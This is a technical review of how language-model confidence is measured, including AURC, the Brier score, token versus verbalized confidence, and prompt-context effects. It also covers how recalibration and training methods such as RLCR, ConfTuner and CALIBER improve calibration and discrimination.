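With ties in random order, AURC is 0.40 for signal A and 0.19 for signal B. Even perfect discrimination would give just under 0.10, because the 40 wrong answers are still included as coverage rises to 100%. AURC depends on accuracy as well as on confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer the same score has an AURC of 0.10, much better than B's. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore subtracts the best possible AURC for the same answers, which leaves 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B.

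### Joining the points

A signal with few distinct values gives only a few points on the curve, so the area under it depends on how one joins them. Signal B has accuracy 0.60 when nothing is rejected and 0.90 when half is rejected. By convention, accuracy is 1 when everything is rejected. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUARC of 0.85. Joining them with steps, which hold accuracy constant until the next cutoff, gives 0.75.

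Signal A can't help a user decide which answers to reject, but it gets an AUARC of 0.80 if the points on its curve are joined with straight lines. This is because the curve then rises from 0.60 to 1, the accuracy assigned by convention when every answer is rejected. Joining the points with steps gives 0.60, which is the model's accuracy.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that this choice can reverse a comparison. They had Qwen3-32B classify texts from four datasets and compared five confidence signals:

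| Signal | Answers with one of the five commonest values | AUARC, lines | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 100% | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Verbalized confidence | 92% | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Verbalized, with two guesses | 93% | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Verbalized, averaged over samples | 45% | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token confidence | 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples came first with straight lines and last with steps. Token confidence hardly ever ties, so its area stayed the same.

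Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which are right for a user who can only move a cutoff but too strict for one willing to reject some tied answers at random. If signal B's user rejects a random half of the answers marked 0.80, the accuracy of the rest is 0.70 on average, compared with 0.75 on the straight line and 0.60 on the step. Random rejection throughout gives B an AUARC of 0.81. Agreement's low rank doesn't depend on how ties are handled here, since its AUROC, which gives ties half credit, was also the lowest of the five at 0.573.

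A model that uses few confidence values also gives the user few cutoffs to choose from. On one set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who wanted 98% had to use the next cutoff, which rejected 39.7%. When the researchers replaced each written number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

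### The thresholds behind a Brier score

AURC averages over coverages, while the Brier score, as Dimitriadis and colleagues interpret it, averages a user's loss over thresholds. The losses in that average, 2(1 − t) and 2t, are the costs in the game with penalty k (1 point for passing on a right answer, k for giving a wrong one) multiplied by 2/(1 + k). (Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2, but the costs they define give half the Brier score.)

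Weighting thresholds equally puts half of the weight on penalties below 1 and only a tenth on penalties above 9, which may not reflect a particular user's stakes. Signals A and B lead to the same decisions at thresholds below 0.60. Between 0.60 and 0.80, B's user accepts everything when it would be better to reject everything, which is why B has the worse Brier score. Between 0.80 and 0.90, B is the better signal even without recalibration, with an average loss of 0.13 compared with 0.18 for A.

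Some medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for including thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for deciding on a biopsy. The logarithmic score puts more weight on extreme thresholds, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). It suits users for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

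The averaging also assumes that the user compares the stated confidence directly with the threshold, as *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) makes explicit. If the user instead tunes the cutoff on past data, the relevant figure is the Brier score after recalibration, and B's is better than A's.

### What human readers make of an answer

Most chatbot users see neither a confidence score nor a record of past answers, so they judge how reliable an answer is from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

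The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which was the token probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for short trivia answers. The researchers chose questions so that low and high model confidence were about equally common.

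They compared the two sets of estimates by ECE and AUROC. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration between the model's confidence and the readers', and the discrimination gap is the difference in discrimination:

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
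| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers were much too confident in the answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. With GPT-4o mini, they were almost as well calibrated as the model, so they had roughly the right idea of how often it was right. But they had little idea which of its answers were right, and the discrimination gap between readers and the model was the largest of the three.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers trusted answers more when the wording was confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

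Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Among these, readers' AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.69, and their ECE was lower for all three models than with the original explanations. This simulates a chatbot that words its answers according to its confidence, but no participant used one. The researchers also used the same data to choose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence. For GPT-3.5, though, the average result over all the boundaries they tried was still better than with the original explanations.

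Discrimination is useful only to someone who has a better option than accepting a doubtful answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, the matching wording improved participants' judgment but not the accuracy of their own answers. They knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they distrusted, and they couldn't skip a question or look anything up.

### Can people correct a miscalibrated number?

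People can learn to correct overconfident numbers if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a simulated AI's predictions, each with a confidence percentage. Participants judged whether each prediction was right and immediately found out if it was. The AI was right half of the time. Each group saw one of four kinds of confidence: reasonable, too high, too low, or reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error. The confidence separated right from wrong predictions equally well in every group.

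| Confidence shown | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, overconfidence no longer put participants at a disadvantage. By then they had in effect learned the right cutoff from past data. Reversed confidence was much harder to use, and 44% of the group given it did not learn to do so, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

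The conditions were unusually favourable, because an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the predictions correctly from the confidence alone. Language models' confidence discriminates far less well, and chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right.

In more realistic settings, confidence displays have had mixed effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions together with AI systems, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in an experiment that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty on relations within the answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches.

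Even perfectly calibrated numbers may need adjusting for human readers, who don't necessarily treat a stated 70% as 70%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) corrects a calibrated model's confidence using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh probabilities and losses. It reports that people made better decisions with the corrected numbers.

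## Does what a model says match the probabilities it assigns?

The confidence a model states often differs from the probability it assigns to its answer. A model can write "90%" after an answer it gave a probability of 15%, and researchers have disagreed about which number better predicts whether the answer is right. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure the numbers. The probability of an answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) reversed the result of 8 out of 20 comparisons by changing only that text.

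### Five signals

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The likelihood of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

likelihood = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its likelihood is their product, 0.36. Extra tokens almost always lower the product, so long answers get low values even when the model is confident in them. The length-normalized likelihood corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.36^(1/3), or about 0.71.

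An answer's likelihood is the probability that the model writes exactly those words. This differs from the probability that the answer is right, because a correct answer has many wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.45, "George Washington" 0.35 and the longest version 0.10. The model has a 0.90 probability of naming Washington, but no single wording reaches 0.50. Length normalization doesn't solve this problem, and the normalized score isn't the probability of any event.

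P(True) avoids the problem because it comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct, which is a question about the answer's meaning rather than its wording. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, calculate it as

P(True) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" before it converts them into probabilities. For each word they use the spelling with the highest score, with or without a capital letter. The result equals the probability of being right only if the model's judgments are calibrated, and it depends on how the experimenter asks. Yeom and colleagues kept the answers of ten open models fixed and translated only the instruction that asks for the judgment. The change of language alone moved ECE by up to 0.04.

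Agreement among samples estimates the probability that a model gives its most common answer, if the experimenter counts different wordings of the same answer together. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to a popular misconception will repeat that wrong answer in nearly every sample.

Verbalized confidence is the only one of the five that is a direct statement about being correct. But the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match any of the other four. If the model gives a phrase such as "highly likely" instead of a number, the experimenter also has to decide what probability the phrase stands for.

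| Signal | Calculation | Probability of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Product of token probabilities | The model writing this exact wording |
| Length-normalized likelihood | Geometric mean of token probabilities | No single event |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" relative to "False" | The model endorsing this answer |
| Agreement | Share of samples with the commonest answer | The model giving an answer with this meaning |
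| Verbalized confidence | Number or phrase the model writes | The answer being right, if taken at face value |

Token confidence is also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering. Suppose a model answers 42 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and 36 in the other 40%. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer is 42", the model only has to copy the number, and the token "42" may have a probability of 0.99. When the reasoning ends with 36 instead, the token "36" may also have a probability of 0.99. At least one of these answers is wrong, but token confidence is the same for both. Agreement would be about 0.6, because it averages over the different lines of reasoning.

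### Comparisons from 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most had learned only to predict text, without later training to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the answer letters were well calibrated. Each letter is a single token, so the wording problem does not arise. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse.

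They then used P(True) on answers that the models had written themselves. Without examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding up to 20 examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, but less for long answers such as computer programs.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, published the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. According to Kim and Kang's review of such studies, Lin, Hilton and Evans compared the stated confidence with the normalized log-probability of the answer and with the log-probability of "True" when the model judged that answer.

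After learning to predict text, chatbots go through further training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. This can concentrate probability on the preferred answer even when the model is unsure. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models' probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but that flattening them with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Calibration curves in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed worse calibration after this further training than before it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found the same general pattern in the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B.

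They then asked whether chat models could simply state better numbers. Five models answered 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Most of the models didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the probability of an answer from its frequency among ten samples. What they call the model's conditional probability is therefore agreement. They also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (higher is better). The results for the trivia questions were as follows:

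| Model | ECE, agreement | ECE, verbalized | Area, agreement | Area, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE for all five models but the higher area for only two. The difference in area doesn't measure discrimination alone, because the area also depends on accuracy, and the two methods used different prompts and could produce different answers.

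The result also depended on when the model stated its probability. The verbalized figures in the table come from prompts that asked for the answer and the probability together. When GPT-3.5 answered first and gave a probability in a second message, its ECE on trivia rose from 0.068 to 0.131, almost as high as the ECE for agreement. On the science questions it rose from 0.234 to 0.340, which made agreement, at 0.256, the better calibrated signal.

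Two studies from 2024 seemed to contradict Tian and colleagues. Miao Xiong and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among samples did better than verbalized confidence. Shiyu Ni and colleagues found that token confidence did better on less common questions. More recently, verbalized confidence has done better than agreement for reasoning models. With eight samples per question, Del and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.814 for verbalized confidence and 0.794 for agreement in mathematics, and 0.726 and 0.713 in the humanities. Agreement still did better on some tasks, including law (0.668, compared with 0.594 for verbalized confidence).

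Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in base models choosing among lettered options, while Tian and colleagues tested chat models that wrote free text. Tian and colleagues' case for verbalized confidence rests mainly on calibration. When they measured areas under the curve for Claude 1 and Llama-2, agreement did better, as it did in Xiong's study. Reasoning models may differ because a single long attempt already considers several possible answers. But the studies also used different prompts, and these explanations don't show how much the prompt matters.

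### The same answers, measured in different places

Kim and Kang designed their comparison to isolate this effect. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gave 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model wrote an answer and a probability in response to Tian and colleagues' prompt. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated probability and its mark as right or wrong the same. They recalculated only the token confidence, which is the length-normalized likelihood of the answer, with different texts before it.

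In the bare context, only the question and the word "Answer:" come before the answer. A second version moves "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply. The third keeps the full prompt that requested an answer and a probability, and the answer follows "Guess:", where the model originally wrote it.

| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
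| Bare question, "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Bare question, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Original prompt, "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Verbalized confidence had a fixed ECE of 0.433 and a fixed AUROC of 0.702. It discriminated better than token confidence read in the bare context, but worse than token confidence read in the original prompt. In all 20 combinations, token confidence had a higher AUROC in the original prompt than in the bare context. Because AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, the text must have changed how the answers ranked by confidence.

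Token confidence has almost the same average ECE in both contexts because large changes cancel out. It was mostly too low in the bare context and always too high on average in the original prompt. An average confidence of 0.73 is much closer than 0.15 to the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time, but much further from the accuracy of one that is right 20% of the time. In individual combinations, the difference in ECE between verbalized and token confidence changed by an average of 0.287 between contexts, almost as much as its average size in the bare context (0.304). The difference in AUROC changed by an average of 0.189, more than its average size in the bare context (0.145).

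The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded zero in both contexts. Without that condition, the AUROC count is 13.

Most of the effect came from telling the model to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.549 to 0.722. Adding the request for a probability changed it by −0.002 or −0.033, depending on what else was in the prompt. The likely reason is that a chat model given a bare question tends to reply in a sentence, so the probability of "Canberra" alone partly reflects how likely the model is to give a one-word answer. When the prompt asks for a short answer, the probability depends more on which city the model would name.

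Results from multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. When the models answered with a letter, changing the context never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. ECE also shifted little for four of the five models, though it shifted a lot for Qwen3.5-9B. However, the bare prompt in this test already told the model to reply with only a letter, so the two contexts were more alike.

The original prompt also favours the answers that the model wrote under it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers under the short-guess instruction and scored both sets in the same contexts. Average token confidence was nearly the same for the two sets in the bare context, but 0.187 higher for the original answers after the original prompt. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because token confidence in the second set also had a much higher AUROC after the original prompt (0.730) than in the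 bare context (0.573). Its AUROC was highest (0.775) after the short-guess prompt that had produced those answers.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where the AUROC of token confidence rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, many base-model answers were dropped because they didn't follow the required format.

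Two careful research groups could therefore test the same models on the same questions and reach opposite conclusions. A group that reads token confidence after the bare question would find that verbalized confidence discriminates better. A group that reads it in the prompt that produced the answer would find that token confidence discriminates better. Published studies do differ in which prompt they use. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies and found that nine obtain the probability signal under a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence and six under one that does. For four of the 15, the original paper doesn't fully specify the context.

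This doesn't settle the dispute between Tian's group and Xiong's, because both measured agreement among sampled answers rather than token probabilities. When sampling, Tian's group asked only for a guess, while Xiong's also asked for confidence. Kim and Kang didn't vary the prompt for sampled answers, so it's unclear whether this difference changes agreement as much as it changes token confidence.

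### How stable is the stated number?

Verbalized confidence stayed constant in this experiment only because the researchers held it fixed. In normal use it also depends on the prompt, including the scale the prompt specifies. Dai and Wang, who found that models use only a few round values, also tested whether this holds on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, where a fifth of the numbers are multiples of five, 71% to 83% of each model's reports were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58% to 68%, and up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the scale.

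Models also adjust poorly when the scale starts higher. Dai and Wang told them that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant absolute certainty. On that scale, 90 corresponds to (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75, so a model that still writes 90 reports less confidence than it would on the usual scale, even if its confidence hasn't changed. For all six models, most reports fell in a narrow band. For Qwen3-30B, the middle 90% of reports covered only 3.1% of the range.

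Discrimination also fell for every model. GPT-5.2's meta-d′, for example, fell from 1.84 to 1.38. Some of this drop may come from the analysis. Dai and Wang separated high from low confidence at 0.90 or 0.95 after rescaling, which corresponds to 96 or 98 on the 60–100 scale, and models that favour 90 and 95 rarely give ratings that high.

A model's stated confidence in the same answer can vary widely with the format of the question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked nine models for their confidence in seven ways. They varied the numerical scale, asked for "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", and offered a list of phrases with or without letters. In an extreme case, GPT-4o correctly named the frog in an old children's television series, but its stated confidence in that answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across the seven prompts. On average, the standard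 deviation across prompts was about 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for all nine models. For the smallest model, OLMo-2 7B, it was 0.25, close to the 0.27 that random numbers would give. Numerical prompts tended to agree more with each other than with the lists of phrases. Similarly, the small models studied by Ghosh and colleagues seemed far more confident when they answered in numbers than when they used verbal labels.

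Xia and colleagues conclude that rewording affects verbalized confidence more than token confidence or P(True), but they did not reword the same request for all three. For verbalized confidence they reworded the request for the confidence number, and for the other two they reworded the request for the answer. When they reworded the request for the answer in all three cases, verbalized confidence was the most stable.

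Verbalized confidence can also be stable because it hardly changes with the answer. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. To measure sensitivity, they calculated how much the difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups exceeded the difference within the largest group. Verbalized confidence scored 0.065, lower than random numbers (0.091), token confidence (0.194) and P(True) (0.229). When asked for the genre of *Amen*, a television comedy, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave "R&B", "gospel", "drama" and "reggae" in different samples and stated 95% confidence for each. P(True) was 0.03 for "R&B" and 0.75 for "drama", which is closer to the correct answer.

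Any change in confidence raises the score on this measure, even one in the wrong direction, so a high score isn't necessarily good. The average is low, but GPT-4o, Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B scored above the random baseline, while the six smaller or less sensitive Qwen and OLMo models scored below it. Still, in a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a confidence score based only on question difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

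Kim and Kang tested the same weakness by replacing the model's answer with one they supplied and having the model write only the probability. Correct reference answers received only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. The two confidences were equal in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received the higher one in 22%. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, averaging 0.18 for the reference answer to an unrelated question.

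In some cases, how an answer was written affected confidence more than whether it was correct. For trivia questions with several accepted forms of the correct answer, the main form received 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. When that alternative replaced the main form, correct answers received slightly less confidence than wrong ones.

A better format can improve a model's reported confidence. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for four guesses with a probability for each, instead of one guess, ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask for all plausible answers, with probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, the model can put the remaining probability on "none of the above". On multiple-choice tests, this method lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.263 to 0.136 and raised its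 AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760, with almost no change in accuracy. The rise in AUROC shows that the new format did more than lower all the confidence scores. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, ECE fell by half but AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All the signals should describe the same answer to the same question and be scored against the same judgment of whether that answer is right. Some methods instead use the probability of the reference answer, not the probability of the model's own answer. Kim and Kang found that this raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.757 to 0.783 with the original prompt. The improvement is of no practical use, because a user who had the reference answer wouldn't need a confidence score.

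The grading rule must also be the same for every signal, but even a shared rule can favour one of them. When Kim and Kang accepted only exact matches, measured accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. In the bare context, token confidence had mostly been too low, so the drop brought measured accuracy closer to it and moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of token confidence. In the original prompt, where both signals were already too high, the comparison moved by only 0.005. The choice of ECE estimator had a much smaller effect, at most 0.027.

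A report should give the full prompt for each signal, including where the answer starts, not just whether the prompt asks for confidence. It should also state how the researchers combined token probabilities, which scale or list of phrases they offered, and whether the model gave its confidence with the answer or afterwards. In the study by Xia and colleagues, the models stated their confidence in a separate step, which had worked worse for GPT-3.5, so the results reflect that way of asking as well as the models. Verbalized confidence had an average ECE of 0.384, worse than the 0.262 for random numbers, and an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.774 for P(True).

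No prompt gives a neutral reading of token confidence, so Kim and Kang recommend choosing one that matches the intended use. If a system uses the score to decide whether to show its own answer, the score should come from the prompt that produced the answer. If it checks answers from another source, a threshold tuned on the model's own answers would reject too many, because answers from elsewhere tend to have lower token confidence.

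## Can recalibration or training improve both?

Recalibration can fix a model's calibration on familiar kinds of questions, but it does little or nothing to improve discrimination. Training can improve both, though calibration is usually much worse on new kinds of questions than on the kind used in training. Calibration error also tends to fall when a model becomes more accurate, even if it has learned nothing about its confidence, so the published figures for frontier models are easy to misread.

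### Recalibration after the fact

The four standard recalibration methods, all listed in *Local Calibration* (2021), leave the model and its answers unchanged. Each uses a set of graded answers to fit a function that converts an old confidence score into a new one.

Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the fraction of answers in that bin that are correct. Isotonic regression, which CORP uses, fits a step function that never decreases. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), isotonic regression generalizes histogram binning because it chooses the bin edges as well as the values.

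Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b. Nixon and colleagues give the formula

new confidence = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Temperature scaling calculates σ(z/T), where the temperature T is the only parameter. For a classifier, z is the raw score behind its probability. For a stated confidence p, z can be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5.

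On signal B, Platt scaling with a = 0.95 and b = −2.16 turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.80 into 0.30, the correct values. Temperature scaling can't do this, because no positive T moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Neither method can use a stated 100% directly, because its log-odds are infinite, so the experimenter first has to replace it with a value such as 99.5%.

These methods work on questions similar to the graded ones because they measure the fraction of answers that are right at each score, which is what defines calibration. With enough graded answers, the only errors left come from chance and from fitting a curve with the wrong shape.

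Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive, so neither changes AUROC. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can change it. In the earlier example of cancelling errors, 65 of the 100 answers at 0.55 were right but only 49 of the 100 at 0.59, which gives an AUROC of 0.42. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and raises AUROC to 0.50. Histogram binning with a separate bin for each value swaps their order and raises it to 0.58. But no function of the old score can separate answers that share a score, as with signal A.

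All four methods assume that a score corresponds to the same accuracy on new questions as on the graded ones. Suppose a model always states 0.90 and is right on 70% of the graded questions, so recalibration turns 0.90 into 0.70. If the model then gets 90% of an easier set right, its original scores match its accuracy and the recalibrated ones are 0.20 too low. Moon's recalibration of P(True) shows the same weakness, as it helped on one set of questions but not when transferred to another.

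### A reward for correctness alone

Training can use more information than the model's existing confidence score, but the usual training of reasoning models doesn't reward them for stating their confidence accurately. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is the same whether the model would report 10% or 100% confidence in its answer, and a lucky guess gets as much reward as a careful solution.

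Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

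| Confidence signal | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Verbalized, after RLVR | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token confidence, after RLVR | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, after RLVR | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Verbalized, after training with a Brier term | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

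After RLVR, the model's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA. At the model's accuracy of 63.0%, a constant confidence of 100% would have scored the same on both. ECE had still improved from 0.53, because accuracy had risen from 39.7%. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but ECE got worse only on the new tasks, where accuracy barely changed.

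Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, the highest in the table. The model's probabilities therefore still carried information about which answers were right, but its written confidence did not reflect that information.

RLVR doesn't always reduce discrimination. When Wang and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a correctness reward, its AUROC on mathematics rose slightly, from 0.719 to 0.732. The reward doesn't score stated confidence, so training can change it differently in different models.

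### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write a confidence q after its answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

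For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.24, even if it honestly states 0.60. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives no penalty. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would favor the deliberately wrong answer even with the correctness term, because the expected penalty for an honest 0.60 is 0.67, more than the expected correctness reward of 0.60.

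RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination. It discriminated almost as well on new tasks, but its calibration carried over only partly. Its ECE on those tasks was 0.21, which was better than the alternatives but seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. The separate classifier, a second copy of the model trained to predict whether answers were right, lost about as much calibration on the new tasks as RLCR did, and more discrimination.

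HotpotQA with missing paragraphs is probably a favourable test, because a model can learn to lower its confidence when the relevant text is absent. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78, compared with 0.67). On other tasks, RLCR did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.33 and 0.55 for the classifier.

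RLCR models also write a short analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence number. This helps, but most of the benefit comes from the reward. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, while the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.34 even when it wrote the same kind of analysis.

### A loss on the confidence tokens

RLCR learns only from the confidence values that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the probabilities of all the values it could have written. After the model has answered, it gives each whole number i from 0 to 100 a probability q_i of being the confidence it states. With y as the outcome, the loss is

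loss = Σ q_i (y − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Moving all the probability to "50" would lower the loss to 0.25. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

They applied the method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 HotpotQA answers and about four minutes of training on four graphics processors. ECE and AUROC improved on average for all three, on HotpotQA and on four other datasets. But Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on school mathematics stayed at 0.13, and Ministral-8B's AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps, stayed at chance level.

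Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Across the five datasets, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. About three quarters of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA. On each of the other four datasets, AUROC rose by less than 0.02, so the improvement there was mostly in calibration.

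### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of success before it starts reasoning or after it has an answer. The first estimate should match the share of its attempts at the question that would succeed, and the second should match the probability that this particular answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state both. They sample a group of attempts at each question and reward the model for giving a first estimate close to the group's success rate and a second close to the outcome of that particular attempt.

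They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On 1,000 other problems from the same source, the results were as follows, with CALIBER judged by the number stated after reasoning:

| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
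| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning is a real counterpart of signal A. Its ECE of 0.023 was almost the best in the table, but its confidence barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

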